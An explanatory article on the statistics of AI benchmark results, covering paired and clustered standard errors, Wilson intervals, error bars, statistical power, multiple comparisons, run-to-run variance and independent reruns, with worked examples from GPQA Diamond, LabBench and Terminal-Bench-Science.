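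For single pass-or-fail attempts, the paired calculation needs only the number of tasks that A passed and B failed and the number that B passed and A failed. The standard error of the gap is roughly the square root of their sum, divided by the number of tasks, n. Suppose one model answers 190 of the 198 GPQA Diamond questions correctly and another answers 188, and they disagree on ten questions, six in favor of the first and four in favor of the second. The gap is 1.0 point with a standard error of √10 / 198, or 1.6 points, so it is far from resolved. It would be unresolved even if the models disagreed on only two questions, both in favor of the first, because one of two equally good models would win both disagreements half the time.

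A resolved difference can also be too small to matter. Wang imagines two models answering 100 true-or-false questions, one with a 60% chance of being right on each question and the other with a 61% chance. With enough trials, a paired comparison will resolve that one-point gap. But if each model could answer many times and submit its most common answer, both would score 100%.

### Several marks for one task

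The benchmarks discussed so far give one mark per task, but Reilly, Damon and McKinnon's *LabBench* (2026) gives about twenty. Their company, Gamow Labs, built 20 tasks from real laboratory records in drug discovery and genomics. (FutureHouse's older LAB-Bench is a different test.) The agent receives the records that existed when a lab had to make a decision, and must commit to a next step. The grader checks its answer against 20 to 22 yes-or-no criteria based on what the lab decided. There are 406 criteria in total, and each model attempted each task once. GPT-6 Astra passed 40.8% of the criteria (95% interval 34% to 48%), and Claude Opus 5.5 passed 40.5% (33% to 49%).

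Treating the 406 criteria as independent questions would give Astra a standard error of 2.4 points and an interval of 36 to 46. This interval is too narrow, because criteria for the same task tend to be met or missed together. An agent that overlooks the decisive dataset will probably get the conclusion wrong, miss the confounding factor and choose the wrong next experiment, losing several marks for one mistake.

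The remedy is a clustered standard error, which allows for related observations. Miller's formula takes each mark's deviation from the overall average, adds up the deviations within each task, and squares the totals. If a task's marks are unrelated, the deviations mostly cancel out and the result is close to the ordinary standard error. The result is larger when the marks within a task tend to be high or low together, because their deviations add up to large totals. Miller reports that on DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage, the clustered standard error was three times the ordinary one.

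Survey statisticians have a shorter formula for the same effect. If each group has m marks and ρ is the correlation between marks in the same group, clustering multiplies the variance by

1 + (m − 1)ρ

On LabBench, Gamow Labs' interval for Astra is about one and a half times as wide as the naive one, so its variance is about 2.1 times as large. With some twenty criteria per task, a ρ of only 0.06 would produce this increase. The 406 criteria would then give about as much information as 190 independent ones. The same formula applies to SciCode, whose test set has 288 subproblems from 65 of its 80 problems. If ρ were 0.5, the 288 results would give about as much information as 106 independent ones.

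Clustered methods estimate the variation between groups from the groups in the sample, so they can be unreliable when there are few groups. *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (Qiu, 2026) tested this with grade-school maths problems made from templates. Across different draws of 100 problems, scores had a standard deviation of 2.7 points when the problems came from 100 templates and 9.2 points when they came from ten. With ten templates, the ordinary 95% intervals were about as narrow as with 100, but contained the true score only 51% of the time. Resampling whole templates, which is similar to using a clustered standard error, raised the coverage to 85% with ten templates and 93% with twenty. LabBench has twenty tasks, so if Gamow Labs used a method of this kind, its intervals may still be slightly too narrow.

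Qiu estimates ρ from earlier results on similar problems and widens the ordinary interval accordingly. On the maths problems, this restored coverage to between 93% and 98% for single-attempt scores. It worked less well when a model got credit for solving a problem in any of 16 attempts.

Astra leads Opus 5.5 by 0.3 points on LabBench. Without task-by-task results, the margin of error on that gap is about 11 points either way, so the benchmark provides almost no evidence about which model is better. Grok 4.7 scored 29.6%, which is 11.2 points below Astra. The margin on that gap is about 10 points, so the difference is just resolved, even though Grok's 95% interval of 23 to 37 overlaps with Astra's. Intervals can overlap in this way because two scores are unlikely to both be off by their full margins in the directions that would close the gap.

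### Small benchmarks and scores near 0% or 100%

The figure of 1.96 standard errors comes from the central limit theorem, under which averages of many independent observations follow a bell curve. Miller recommends relying on the theorem, but Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Position*, object that many benchmarks are too small for that, including the specialized ones used to test leading models.

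The formula fails most plainly at the ends of the scale. If a model passes 20 tasks out of 20, then p(1 − p) is zero, and the interval runs from 100% to 100%. In LabBench, no agent passed any of the 13 criteria about which experiment should come first, and the formula would give 0% with no uncertainty. Yet when Gamow Labs gave Astra a one-sentence hint for each of five core decisions that every agent had got wrong, Astra got all five right.

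A model with a true success rate of 98% will pass all of 100 tasks about 13% of the time, and each time the formula will produce an interval of zero width that excludes the true rate. The formula also has problems with scores slightly below 100%, where the interval can extend above 100%.

Bowyer and colleagues simulated benchmark results from 100 known success rates, drawn at random between 0 and 1. For each rate, they generated 200 sets of results at each of four benchmark sizes (3, 10, 30 and 100 questions) and counted how often each method's interval contained the true rate. With 100 questions, the usual 95% interval contained it only 92.5% of the time, and it did so less often on smaller benchmarks. Bootstrapping, which estimates uncertainty by drawing new samples from the observed results, also performed poorly.

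For a single score, they recommend the Wilson interval or a simple Bayesian one. The Wilson interval contains every true score that could plausibly have produced the observed one, with the standard error calculated at each candidate score instead of at the observed score. For 20 passes out of 20, it runs from 84% to 100%. For 190 right answers out of 198, the usual formula gives 93.2% to 98.7%, while Wilson gives 92.2% to 97.9%. The widths are similar, but the Wilson interval extends further below the observed score, in case the model was lucky.

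The Bayesian method starts by treating all success rates as equally likely, then updates on the passes and fails. Bowyer and colleagues also recommend it for comparing two models, partly because it gives the probability that A is better than B, which most readers think they get from a confidence interval. One version accounts for the tasks the models share, and another accounts for clusters. On small clustered benchmarks, the clustered version was the only method they tried that achieved the right coverage. The coverage of Miller's clustered formula was too low.

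These simulations favored the Bayesian methods somewhat, because the true success rates came from the same even distribution that the methods assume. Bowyer and colleagues also tried other distributions, and the Bayesian intervals still generally did at least as well as the usual ones.

At 100 questions, the usual intervals need to be about a tenth wider to be right on average. Ignoring clusters on LabBench causes a larger error. For a score between about 20% and 80% on a benchmark with a few hundred separate tasks, Miller's formulas are good enough. Near 100%, where the best models now score on GPQA Diamond, the Wilson interval is safer and just as easy to calculate.

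### Error bars on a chart

Most readers encounter uncertainty as an error bar, which can mean different things. Some AI developers draw bars that extend one standard error either side of the score, but few of them say so. Arawjo (2026), in *Why AI developers should use confidence intervals, not standard errors*, argues that this misleads people. A bar of one standard error covers the true value only about 68% of the time, but viewers who see two bars that don't overlap treat the difference as practically certain.

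If two models have equal standard errors and independent scores, and their one-standard-error bars just touch, two equally good models would produce a gap at least that large about 16% of the time. If their 95% intervals just touch, the figure is about 0.6%. Looking for a gap between the bars is therefore too lenient a test with one-standard-error bars and too strict with 95% intervals, where it will miss some real differences. Being too strict is the better mistake with launch charts, because developers publish them to persuade people that one model is ahead.

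Labels on error bars often don't state what the bars show. Arawjo found that Anthropic described some error bars as coming from bootstrap sampling within problems, but didn't state whether they showed a standard error or a confidence interval. If Anthropic resampled only the trials within each problem, the bars also leave out the variance between problems. METR, an independent evaluator, was the only developer or tester he found using 95% intervals as error bars.

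Miller suggests printing the standard error in parentheses beneath each score. This doesn't conflict with Arawjo's advice, because a number in a table doesn't create the same illusion as a short bar on a chart, and readers can use it in the formulas above. The interval for the difference between two models' scores is the most useful figure for comparing them, and Miller recommends publishing that too.

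### How large a gap 198 questions can detect

Testers can do most of this arithmetic before they run anything. Power is the probability that a test detects a difference that really exists, and researchers commonly aim for 80%. For an 80% chance of a resolved difference, the true gap has to be at least 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.8 standard errors. The first number is the usual threshold, and the second allows for the chance that bad luck makes the measured gap smaller than the true one. Turning this round gives the number of tasks needed to detect a gap δ:

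n = 2.8² × V / δ²

Here V is the variance of the difference between the two models' results on a single task. For two models near 90% with one attempt per question, V is 2 × 0.09 × (1 − r).

| Correlation between the models | Smallest gap that 198 questions can detect | Questions needed for a two-point gap |
|---|---|---|
| 0, or an unpaired comparison | 8.4 points | About 3,500 |
| 0.3 | 7.1 | About 2,500 |
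| 0.5 | 6.0 | About 1,800 |
| 0.7 | 4.6 | About 1,100 |

At a correlation of 0.5, detecting a two-point gap would take a benchmark nine times the size of GPQA Diamond. If one model is truly two points better, it will have a resolved lead on the 198 questions only about 15% of the time, and it will score below the worse model about one time in six. When it does have a resolved lead, that lead will overstate the true gap, because a measured gap must reach 4.2 points to count as resolved, more than double the true gap.

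Running more trials per question lowers the smallest detectable gap, but not enough to detect a two-point difference. Suppose that two thirds of V comes from run-to-run variance, which is plausible because Wang found that run-to-run variance is usually the larger part of V in paired comparisons. Ten trials per question would then lower the smallest detectable gap from 6.0 points to 3.8, and unlimited trials would lower it to 3.4.

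Miller similarly calculates that a benchmark needs 969 questions to detect a three-point gap when the models' scores vary evenly between 0 and 1, and recommends at least 1,000 for new benchmarks. Correcting the paired variance to 1/12 lowers the requirement to 727. For a 198-question test, Miller finds that running ten trials instead of one reduces the smallest detectable gap from 13.2 points to 7.5. The corrected figures are 12.9 and 6.8. These corrected gaps are larger than those in the table because scores vary more by chance when the average is near 50% than when it is near 90%.

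As scores approach 100%, chance affects them less, but the largest possible lead also shrinks. On GPQA Diamond, a flawless model would beat one with a true score of 96% by four points, which is about the smallest gap that 198 questions can detect at that level. So no future model, however good, can have a reliably detectable lead on this benchmark over a model that scores much above 96%.

Some benchmark builders have begun to publish these limits. *PolyRoute* (2026), a multilingual test of how well AI systems direct requests, has 322 items in its main test set. Its top five systems disagree on an average of 3.6% of them, so with a stricter false-alarm rate of 1%, the smallest detectable gap is 3.6 points. The largest gap among the five is 2.8 points. *PolyRoute* doesn't rank systems by language, because with about 26 items per language, even a gap of 30 points could go undetected. Splitting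 a scientific benchmark by field creates the same problem. Kan and colleagues' GDPx, for example, has about 19 tasks per domain.

### Comparing many models at once

A 5% false-alarm rate applies to a single comparison, but five models make ten pairs and nine make 36. If all five models were equally good and the ten comparisons were independent, the chance of at least one false alarm would be about 40%. The comparisons share models, so the exact figure is different, but the risk still grows as more models are compared.

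Chandrahas (2026), in *evalci*, compared all 36 pairs of the nine models whose MMLU scores Meta listed in its report on the Llama 3 models. MMLU is a general-knowledge exam with 14,042 questions, about 70 times as many as GPQA Diamond. To correct for the number of comparisons, Chandrahas used Holm's method, which ranks them from strongest to weakest. The strongest has to pass a threshold 36 times stricter than usual, the next 35 times stricter, and so on until one fails. Even on a test this large, three of the eight gaps between neighbors in the ranking (0.8, 1.0 and 1.3 points) were not significant after the correction. By the unpaired formula, each of the three would have passed the usual 5% test on its own. Chandrahas had only the overall scores, and a paired comparison might have confirmed some of these gaps.

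For interval estimates on benchmarks with fewer than 100 tasks, *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) recommends the Šidák correction, which widens every interval so that all of them are right at once 95% of the time. With ten pairwise comparisons, each interval extends 2.8 standard errors either side instead of 1.96. Astra's 11.2-point lead over Grok 4.7 on LabBench just exceeds the unpaired margin of error when tested alone, but it falls short of the corrected margin of about 14 points. If the two models' results have a correlation of 0.5 across tasks, the corrected paired margin would be about 10 points, and the lead would exceed it. Gamow Labs could settle which margin applies by publishing the task-by-task scores.

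A reader who chose a single comparison before seeing the results doesn't need the correction. A laboratory that decided in advance to choose between Astra and Opus 5.5, for example, is making one comparison, however many other models are in the table. Someone who scans the table for the largest gap has in effect made all the comparisons and does need the correction. *Quantifying Ranking Uncertainty in LLM Benchmarks* (2026) makes the same distinction for ranks. The interval for one model's rank can be fairly narrow if the reader chose that model beforehand, but a reader who picks models after seeing the results needs wider, simultaneous intervals. Headlines about a new leader almost always need the wider intervals too, because their writers picked the model for its high rank.

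## Experiments that repeat the same test

Miller's formulas split the uncertainty of a score into run-to-run variance and between-task variance. More trials reduce only the run-to-run variance. The size of each part depends on the model and the benchmark, and testers have to run the same test several times to measure both. Few people have done this for scientific tasks, so much of the evidence comes from coding, mathematics and counting objects in pictures.

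### Repeated runs in science

*Automating ML for Science* (Zhong, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI agents can improve the machine-learning models that scientists use. The agent gets the paper, code and training data of a published benchmark, and has 12 hours and eight high-end graphics processors to beat the best published result. A separate agent measures the improvement on data the first agent never saw. The test, called Agent4Sci, covers 20 benchmarks in 11 fields. Zhong and colleagues ran Claude Opus 4.6 three more times on six of the benchmarks.

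| Benchmark | What the scientific model does | Improvement, original run | Improvement, three further runs | Mean and standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ATAT | Classifies changing objects in the sky | 0.8% | 0.5%, 0.9%, −0.3% | 0.5 ± 0.5 |
| DART-Eval | Predicts chromatin activity from DNA | 6.1% | 5.8%, 6.4%, 6.2% | 6.1 ± 0.3 |
| TIDMAD | Removes noise from dark-matter data | 7.4% | 7.7%, 7.1%, 7.8% | 7.5 ± 0.3 |
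| CheMixHub | Predicts properties of chemical mixtures | 11.9% | 12.4%, 10.7%, 11.3% | 11.6 ± 0.7 |
| Mars-Bench | Finds terrain features in images of Mars | 46.4% | 45.1%, 47.6%, 44.3% | 45.9 ± 1.5 |
| PFDelta | Estimates power flow in electricity grids | 64.4% | 65.3%, 32.5%, 29.4% | 47.9 ± 19.6 |

Zhong and colleagues conclude that gains from engineering are stable across runs, while gains from insight are not. On Mars-Bench, most of the improvement came from switching to a stronger standard component, which the agent did in every run. On PFDelta, the large gain depended on a non-obvious rewrite of the training objective, which the agent found in only two of the four runs.

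Several benchmarks support the engineering half of that conclusion, but only PFDelta supports the insight half, and two successes in four runs are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from 15% to 85%. Still, a test that depends on one decisive idea will naturally give all-or-nothing results, and much of scientific research also depends on such ideas.

A different result on PFDelta alone could have changed the ranking of the agents. Averaged over the 20 benchmarks, Opus 4.6 improved on the published results by 10.4% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 by 9.6%. If Opus's PFDelta score had come from the run that gained 29.4%, Opus would have averaged about 8.7% and ranked second. Zhong and colleagues give run-to-run variation as a reason not to read their averages as a leaderboard.

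Estévez, Espejo-Moreira and colleagues (2026) compared thirteen Claude, Gemini and GPT models on a more routine job, turning astronomers' questions into working database queries. Their paper, *Querying an astronomical database using large language models*, in the journal *Astronomy and Astrophysics*, used the database of ALeRCE, a Chilean-led service that classifies changing objects in sky surveys. Each model answered each of the 52 test questions (32 simple, 10 medium and 10 hard) ten times.

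Estévez and colleagues ranked the best six models with a permutation test, which doesn't assume that scores follow a bell curve. The test pools the ten run scores of one model with the ten of another, repeatedly shuffles them into two new groups of ten, and counts how often the shuffled groups differ by as much as the real ones. If they rarely do, random variation between runs is a poor explanation for the gap. The researchers also corrected for the number of comparisons. Claude Opus 4.6 came first overall, ahead of Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5.2-Codex, but its lead varied by question type, and it was not in the top group for every type.

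The test is sound, but it only shows whether models differ on these particular questions, because it shuffles runs. Suppose that two models give the same answers every time, and that one gets five of the ten hard questions right while the other gets four. Over ten runs each, one model always scores 50% and the other always scores 40%. Only two of the 184,756 ways to split those scores into groups of ten give a gap as large as the real one, so the test finds a highly significant difference even though their scores differ by only one question. The ranking therefore shows which models would score higher again on these 52 questions, but it is much weaker evidence of how they would compare on another 52 questions from astronomers. Opus 4.6 retrieved exactly the right objects for 59% of the hard questions but only 44% of the medium ones, which suggests that results from ten questions can be misleading.

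### Repeated runs in coding, mathematics and counting

Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, measured both kinds of variance on coding problems. They ran 16 models on 99 recent exercises from the programming site LeetCode, five times with each of two versions of the prompt, for 15,840 runs in total. They used LeetCode's own judge to check whether each program passed.

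The models were fairly consistent. On average, 80% of the problems had the same result in all five runs, either all passes or all failures, and extra runs of those problems add almost no information. Even unlimited runs would narrow the 95% confidence interval by only 14% for the median model and 23% for the model with the most to gain. Most of the problems were either well within a model's ability or well beyond it. Miller's example spreads difficulty evenly, so many more of its tasks fall in between, and unlimited runs would narrow the interval by 42%.

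The 23% limit applies to this benchmark at a low temperature of 0.3, and it excludes two models whose settings Zhou and colleagues could not hold constant. One, OpenAI's reasoning model o4-mini, would have gained up to 31% with the shorter prompt. Today's leading models also reason at length before answering, so the limit may be higher for them.

Zhou and colleagues then compared each model with the next one down the ranking. They resampled whole problems, using the same ones for both models in a paired comparison. Even so, 12 of the 15 neighboring pairs were unresolved, including every pair within the top three. With about 100 tasks and five runs of each, the largest unresolved gap was 5.5 points, and the three resolved gaps were between 6.9 and 8.3.

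They also tested the effect of treating five runs of 99 problems as 495 independent results. The resulting interval is about half as wide as it should be for a claim about new problems, and about twice as wide as it should be for a claim about rerunning the same 99 problems.

In *Do Repetitions Matter?*, Alvarado Gonzalez, Bruno Hernandez and colleagues (2025) had eight models attempt 105 mathematics problems three times each, in English and Spanish, with and without an instruction to reason step by step. In 10 of 12 cases, a single run ranked at least one pair of models in a different order from the three-run result. Two runs removed about 83% of these reversals, although the standard error fell by only about 5% between one run and three.

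The figure of 10 out of 12 makes the rankings sound less stable than they were, because eight models make 28 pairs and one swapped pair was enough to count a ranking as unstable. The three-run result also includes the run it was used to judge, and any two runs make up most of it, so the two-run ranking was bound to agree with it more often. When Alvarado Gonzalez and colleagues compared models statistically, moving from one run to three did not change any verdict. Repetition mainly reordered models that were too close to call and left large gaps intact, which matters to anyone who reads a leaderboard as a strict order.

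Models also differ in how much their results vary from run to run. In the mathematics test, models of the GPT-4 family changed their answers on about 35% of the problems between runs, while Grok 4 changed its answers on about 10%. *DecoyCount* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) provides figures for newer models. It has 1,586 pictures that invite miscounting, such as six bottles in packaging printed with "24". Six models answered each of three versions of the questions three times. Averaged over the three versions, scores had a standard deviation between runs of about 0.4 points for GPT-6 Astra, about 1.1 for Kimi K3, and between 0.6 and 0.7 for the other four models.

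If those figures are right, the average of about seven Kimi K3 runs is as steady as a single run of Astra. But each figure comes from only nine runs, and a range this wide would appear more than one time in twenty even if all six models were equally noisy. The difference is therefore weak evidence that Kimi K3 is unusual, though it is a good reason to check each model's noise separately.

Zhang and colleagues calculate that, across all models and versions, two single runs must differ by 1.93 points before the gap exceeds run-to-run noise. The threshold is small because the test has 1,586 pictures, and it applies only to reruns on those same pictures.

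### Three trials at each of 70 tasks

Terminal-Bench-Science 0.1 is the most prominent scientific benchmark with published error bars. Each model attempts each of the 70 tasks in three independent trials. The newest of the 17 models on Snorkel AI's leaderboard is Claude Opus 5.5, from 22 September, so the later GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 have no scores. GPT-6 Astra scores 68.1% ±3.2 and Opus 5.5 scores 63.3% ±3.3.

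The leaderboard doesn't define its ± figures, but they are one standard error, not a 95% interval, and are calculated as if every trial were independent. Astra passed 143 of its 210 trials, which gives a standard error of √(0.681 × 0.319 / 210), or 3.2 points. The same calculation gives 3.3 for Opus 5.5 and reproduces the printed figure for all 17 models. It treats three trials of one task as if they were trials of three different tasks.

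If instead the three trials of a task always agreed, the second and third would add no information, and the sample would be 70 results. The standard error would be √(0.681 × 0.319 / 70), or 5.6 points, for Astra and 5.8 for Opus 5.5. But each model had at least one task with mixed results, because 143 and 133 aren't divisible by three. The right standard error for a claim about similar tasks is somewhere between the two extremes.

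D'Oro, Silwal and colleagues (2026) also criticize treating related results as independent in *Computer Use at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, a paper from Meta on agents that operate a screen. In their simulations of realistic benchmarks, intervals calculated this way could miss the true value more than half the time. They recommend resampling at each level of the benchmark, so that the interval reflects differences between tasks as well as between attempts.

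The table gives the 95% margin of error on the gap between neighboring models, from the unpaired formula.

| Comparison | Gap | Margin if all trials are independent | Margin if trials of a task always agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra over Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.8 points | 9.1 points | 15.7 points |
| Claude Opus 5.5 over Claude Fable 5.1 | 23.3 | 9.3 | 16.1 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 over Claude Opus 5 | 10.0 | 9.1 | 15.7 |
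| Claude Opus 5 over GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.6 | 8.4 | 14.5 |

Under both assumptions, Opus 5.5's lead over Fable 5.1 is resolved and Astra's lead over Opus 5.5 is not. Fable 5.1's lead over Opus 5 is resolved only if the correlation between trials of the same task is below about 0.1. Zhou and colleagues found correlations of 0.59 to 0.95 on their coding problems under the longer prompt. Results on agent tasks may be less consistent than on short coding exercises, but probably not enough to bring the correlation that low.

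Only one of the 16 pairs of neighbors on the leaderboard is clearly separated on these figures, so the exact order is mostly guesswork. The leaderboard still shows that Astra and Opus 5.5 are well ahead of the other models, and that the models in the middle are well ahead of those at the bottom.

The nine-point gain that OpenAI claims for GPT-6.2 Astra over GPT-6 Astra is also close to the smallest difference the benchmark can reliably detect. If OpenAI also ran three trials of each task, the margin of error on that gain is between 8 and 9 points if the trials are independent, and about 15 points if trials of the same task always agree.

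### What task-by-task results could add

The leaderboard reports only totals, so readers can't compare the two models task by task. With the results for each task, a tester could measure how often repeated trials of a task agree, instead of guessing between the two extremes. The tester could also keep differences in task difficulty that affect both models from obscuring the comparison.

Pairing the results probably wouldn't resolve the 4.8-point gap between Astra and Opus 5.5. If trials agree as often as they did for the median model in Zhou and colleagues' experiment, the unpaired margin of error is about 14 points. Pairing lowers it to about 10 points if the two models' results have a correlation of 0.5, and to about 8 if the correlation is 0.7. Resolving the gap would take a correlation of about 0.9, well above the usual range of 0.3 to 0.7.

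Counting tasks leads to the same answer. If every task had a consistent result, Astra would have passed about 48 tasks and Opus 5.5 about 44. In the best case for Astra, it would have passed every task Opus 5.5 did, plus four more. But when two equally good models disagree on four tasks, one of them will pass all four one time in eight.

Pairing could help more with Fable 5.1 and Opus 5. Their gap is ten points, and a correlation of just over 0.5 between their results would be enough to resolve it. Results from two models by the same developer may well be that correlated.

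The results better support a narrower claim, that Astra would beat Opus 5.5 again on the same 70 tasks. Differences between tasks no longer count towards the margin of error, which falls to between 4.6 and 5.1 points if trials agree about as often as in the coding and mathematics experiments. Astra's lead of 4.8 points is right at that limit. Astra would probably score higher again on these tasks, but that is a much weaker claim than that it is better at this kind of science.

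The data for such calculations already exist for a related benchmark. *Terminal Bench 2.0* (simonw, 2026) loads 10,947 individual trial results into a database, covering 27 combinations of agent and model on 89 software tasks. The Terminal-Bench team also designed the science tasks so that people can reuse, regrade or rerun earlier trials with one command. Publishing a 70-row table of each model's passes would take almost no work and would improve these comparisons more than another round of trials.

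### Why temperature zero doesn't make runs identical

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It calculates a probability for every possible next token and draws one at random according to those probabilities. At temperature zero, it should always take the most probable one. The same prompt should then produce the same answer every time, so repeated trials would be pointless.

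Blackwell, Barry and Cohn (2024), in *Towards Reproducible LLM Evaluation*, found that fixing a model's settings often fails to make its answers repeatable. They asked six models questions about compass directions up to 30 times, with the temperature at zero and, where the software allowed it, a fixed seed (the number that starts the random generator). A small Llama 3 model on a single Mac always gave the same answers, but no combination of settings made all the cloud-hosted models do so. These models are old, but Estévez and colleagues saw the same problem in 2026 with their database queries. At temperature zero, Claude 3.7 and GPT-4o still varied noticeably, while Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash varied less.

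Rounding is one reason a model can give different answers to the same question. Computers store numbers with limited precision, so the order of an addition can change the result. In standard double-precision arithmetic, adding 0.1 and 0.2 and then 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while adding 0.2 and 0.3 first gives a result that displays as 0.6. A data center splits a model's calculations across many processors, and the order in which the parts finish varies with the hardware and the workload. The resulting differences are tiny and usually don't matter, but when two tokens are almost equally probable, they can change which one ranks higher. Every later token depends on the earlier ones, so the rest of the answer can change too.

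Long answers therefore vary more than short ones, and Estévez and colleagues give this as the reason their harder questions showed more variation. If the chance of such a switch were one in a million per token, an answer of 500 tokens would almost never change, but a trial in which the agent writes a million tokens would diverge 63% of the time.

Scores can also vary for reasons unrelated to the model's arithmetic. An agent's program may finish just before a time limit in one trial and just after it in the next. On LeetCode, identical code can pass or fail depending on how busy the judge is, and about 7% of the runs in Zhou and colleagues' experiment failed for exceeding a time limit. The company that serves the model can also affect the score. Over 90 runs each, Blackwell and colleagues measured 83.3% for GPT-3.5 Turbo through Microsoft's service and 84.0% through OpenAI's, a small difference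 but more than chance would explain.

Some models don't let testers set the temperature. Zhou and colleagues, for example, couldn't set it for OpenAI's o4-mini. Where the setting exists, changing it may not affect the average score much. Zhang and colleagues ran a Qwen model at temperatures of 0.3, 0.6 and 1.0 and got 28.1%, 28.1% and 27.2%. At 1.5 the score fell to 11.9%, partly because one answer in eight no longer contained a number. Testers who run several trials at the developer's recommended temperature get a result that reflects what users see, and they can measure how much scores vary between runs. Setting the temperature to zero doesn't remove that variance, and a single trial can't measure it.

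### How many repeats are worth buying

The table shows how extra trials would affect GPT-6 Astra's score on Terminal-Bench-Science, where one pass through the 70 tasks costs about $1,700. The middle column assumes that trials agree as often as they did for the median model on the LeetCode problems, and the last column uses Miller's example with evenly spread difficulty. Agent tasks probably fall between these two cases.

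| Trials per task | Cost for GPT-6 Astra | Narrower interval, LeetCode pattern | Narrower interval, even difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $1,700 | – | – |
| 2 | $3,300 | 7% | 18% |
| 3 | $5,000 | 9% | 25% |
| 5 | $8,300 | 11% | 32% |
| 10 | $16,700 | 12% | 37% |
| Unlimited | – | 14% | 42% |

Repeating a test gives most of its benefit by the third trial. With the LeetCode pattern, running each of the 70 tasks two more times narrows the interval about as much as adding 14 new tasks would.

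New tasks are expensive, though, and Zhou and colleagues give a formula for dividing the money. The best number of trials per task is

R = √((run-to-run variance / between-task variance) × (cost of a task / cost of a trial))

If tasks are free, it is always better to run a new task once than an old task twice. Repeats become worthwhile when a new task costs several times as much as a trial. The whole leaderboard of 17 models cost about $64,000, or roughly $300 for every model to try one task once. At that price, three trials per task is best if a new task costs about $8,100 to build, assuming the LeetCode pattern of difficulty, or about $1,400, assuming even difficulty. Either price is plausible for tasks that working scientists write and several reviewers check, so three trials looks sensible. Terminal-Bench 2.1, a coding benchmark, uses five. The exact number matters little, because the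 interval changes slowly around the best value.

Open-ended research is the exception. An agent that finds the decisive idea in half its runs, as Opus 4.6 did on PFDelta, has a one-in-eight chance of missing it in all three of three runs. Comparing two such agents takes many more runs or a large number of similar problems, and few testers will pay for either when each run takes 12 hours on eight graphics processors.

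Testers can also learn more from the same number of trials by changing the task slightly each time. D'Oro and colleagues show why the variation matters with a script of about one megabyte that replays an AI agent's recorded clicks without using what is on the screen. On OSWorld, a computer-use benchmark where each task always starts in the same state, the script scored 71.1%, against 70.6% for the model it copied. On their own benchmark, which varies the data, appearance and starting screen, the model scored 45.7% and the script 6.9%. A scientific benchmark could similarly give the agent a different sample of lakes or cells in each trial. The extra trials would then also reduce part of the between-task variance.

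Repeating a test makes the score more reliable only if testers average the trials. Some instead count a task as solved if any of several attempts succeeds, so more attempts raise the score. A model with a 50% chance of solving each task would score about 88% with three attempts.

Testers need at least two trials per task, even where repeats add almost no precision. With one trial per task, they have only a list of passes and fails, and can't tell a task that the model always passes from one that it passed by luck. They can use that list to calculate an interval for new tasks, but not to determine whether a lead would hold in a rerun on the same tasks, how noisy each model is, or whether more trials are worth the money.

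Zhou and colleagues found that two or three runs are enough to estimate these quantities roughly, provided that the tester keeps the result for each problem. Two runs of 99 problems then give 99 comparisons of a model with itself, while the two total scores alone give only one, which is far too few. Blackwell and colleagues use a formula to predict the result of repeating the whole experiment. Its margin is 12.7 times the observed standard deviation after two runs, 3.5 times after three and 1.8 times after five. A developer that runs a benchmark three times and publishes only the average leaves out most of this information.

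## Independent reruns and changes of test setup

Anthropic reported a score of 65% on GPQA Diamond for one version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. When Epoch AI ran the benchmark 16 times on the same version, the model averaged 55%, with a standard error of three points. A ten-point gap would arise by chance less than 1% of the time, even if Anthropic ran the test only once and every question was close to a coin toss for the model. Epoch AI attributes the gap to different settings but can't say which ones, because testers often don't publish the prompt and temperature they used.

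Anthropic could have repeated its own test many times without discovering this. Discovering it takes a second tester or a deliberate change in the test conditions.

### How outside testers fix the conditions

In its own runs, Epoch AI uses the default temperature of each developer's API and no system prompt (the standing instructions that precede a conversation). It asks the model to reason step by step and gives no worked examples. Anyone can read the logs of the models' answers.

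Testers set up even this simple test differently. In a later newsletter, Epoch AI compared four public programs for running GPQA Diamond and found four different prompts and default temperatures of 0, 0.5, 0.5 and 1. Even the two programs written by OpenAI differ. Epoch AI then varied the prompt and temperature for gpt-oss, an open-weight model from OpenAI. Average scores ranged from 74% to 80%, no more than they vary between runs with the same setup. Epoch AI also reports that developers' scores on GPQA Diamond match those from independent runs. The mismatch over Claude 3.5 Sonnet probably arose because older models were more sensitive to the wording of a prompt.

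Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* lists identical conditions for all models as a principle, but the company varies some settings by model type. Reasoning models normally run at a temperature of 0.6 and get whatever token limit their developer allows, while other models run at 0 and can write at most 16,384 tokens. A tight limit would lower the scores of the models that reason longest, because a model that runs out of tokens mid-calculation has no answer to grade. If a question still fails after 30 retries, staff review it by hand. The company withholds results distorted by persistent server failures.

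Identical rules can still affect models differently. On HLE-Diamond, 272 of the 1,000 questions include an image. A model that can't process images receives only the text of those questions, but Artificial Analysis still grades it on all 1,000. This is reasonable for a buyer who wants to know how much of the exam a model can do, but it is a poor way to compare two models' knowledge of chemistry if only one can see the diagrams.

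Testers also choose how to combine the trials. Artificial Analysis' *VIALS-AA* (2026) has 161 tasks on interpreting scientific images, and every model attempts each task three times in Stirrup, the company's own harness. On 6 November, Gemini 4 Carbon led with 64%. It answered 103 tasks correctly in all three trials, two more than GPT-6 Astra. Since 103 out of 161 is 64.0%, the score seems to count only the tasks that a model gets right every time. That rule is much stricter than pass@1. A model with an 80% chance of passing each task would score 80% on pass@1 but about 51% here, so VIALS-AA scores aren't comparable with pass@1 scores from other leaderboards.

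### What outside testers found for GPT-6 Astra

Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking GPT-6 Astra* (2026) reported mixed results on 3 September, the day OpenAI claimed new science records for the model. Astra scored six points higher than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, on Humanity's Last Exam but two to three points lower on SciCode. The two models tied on Artificial Analysis' overall index, five points behind Claude Fable 5.1.

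Astra's gain on Humanity's Last Exam is much better supported than its loss on SciCode. Artificial Analysis uses the exam's 2,158 questions that have no image, so the margin of error on the gain is at most three points. On SciCode, a drop of two to three points is only six to nine of the 288 subproblems, too few to establish a real difference. Astra probably improved on the exam and may not have got worse at scientific programming.

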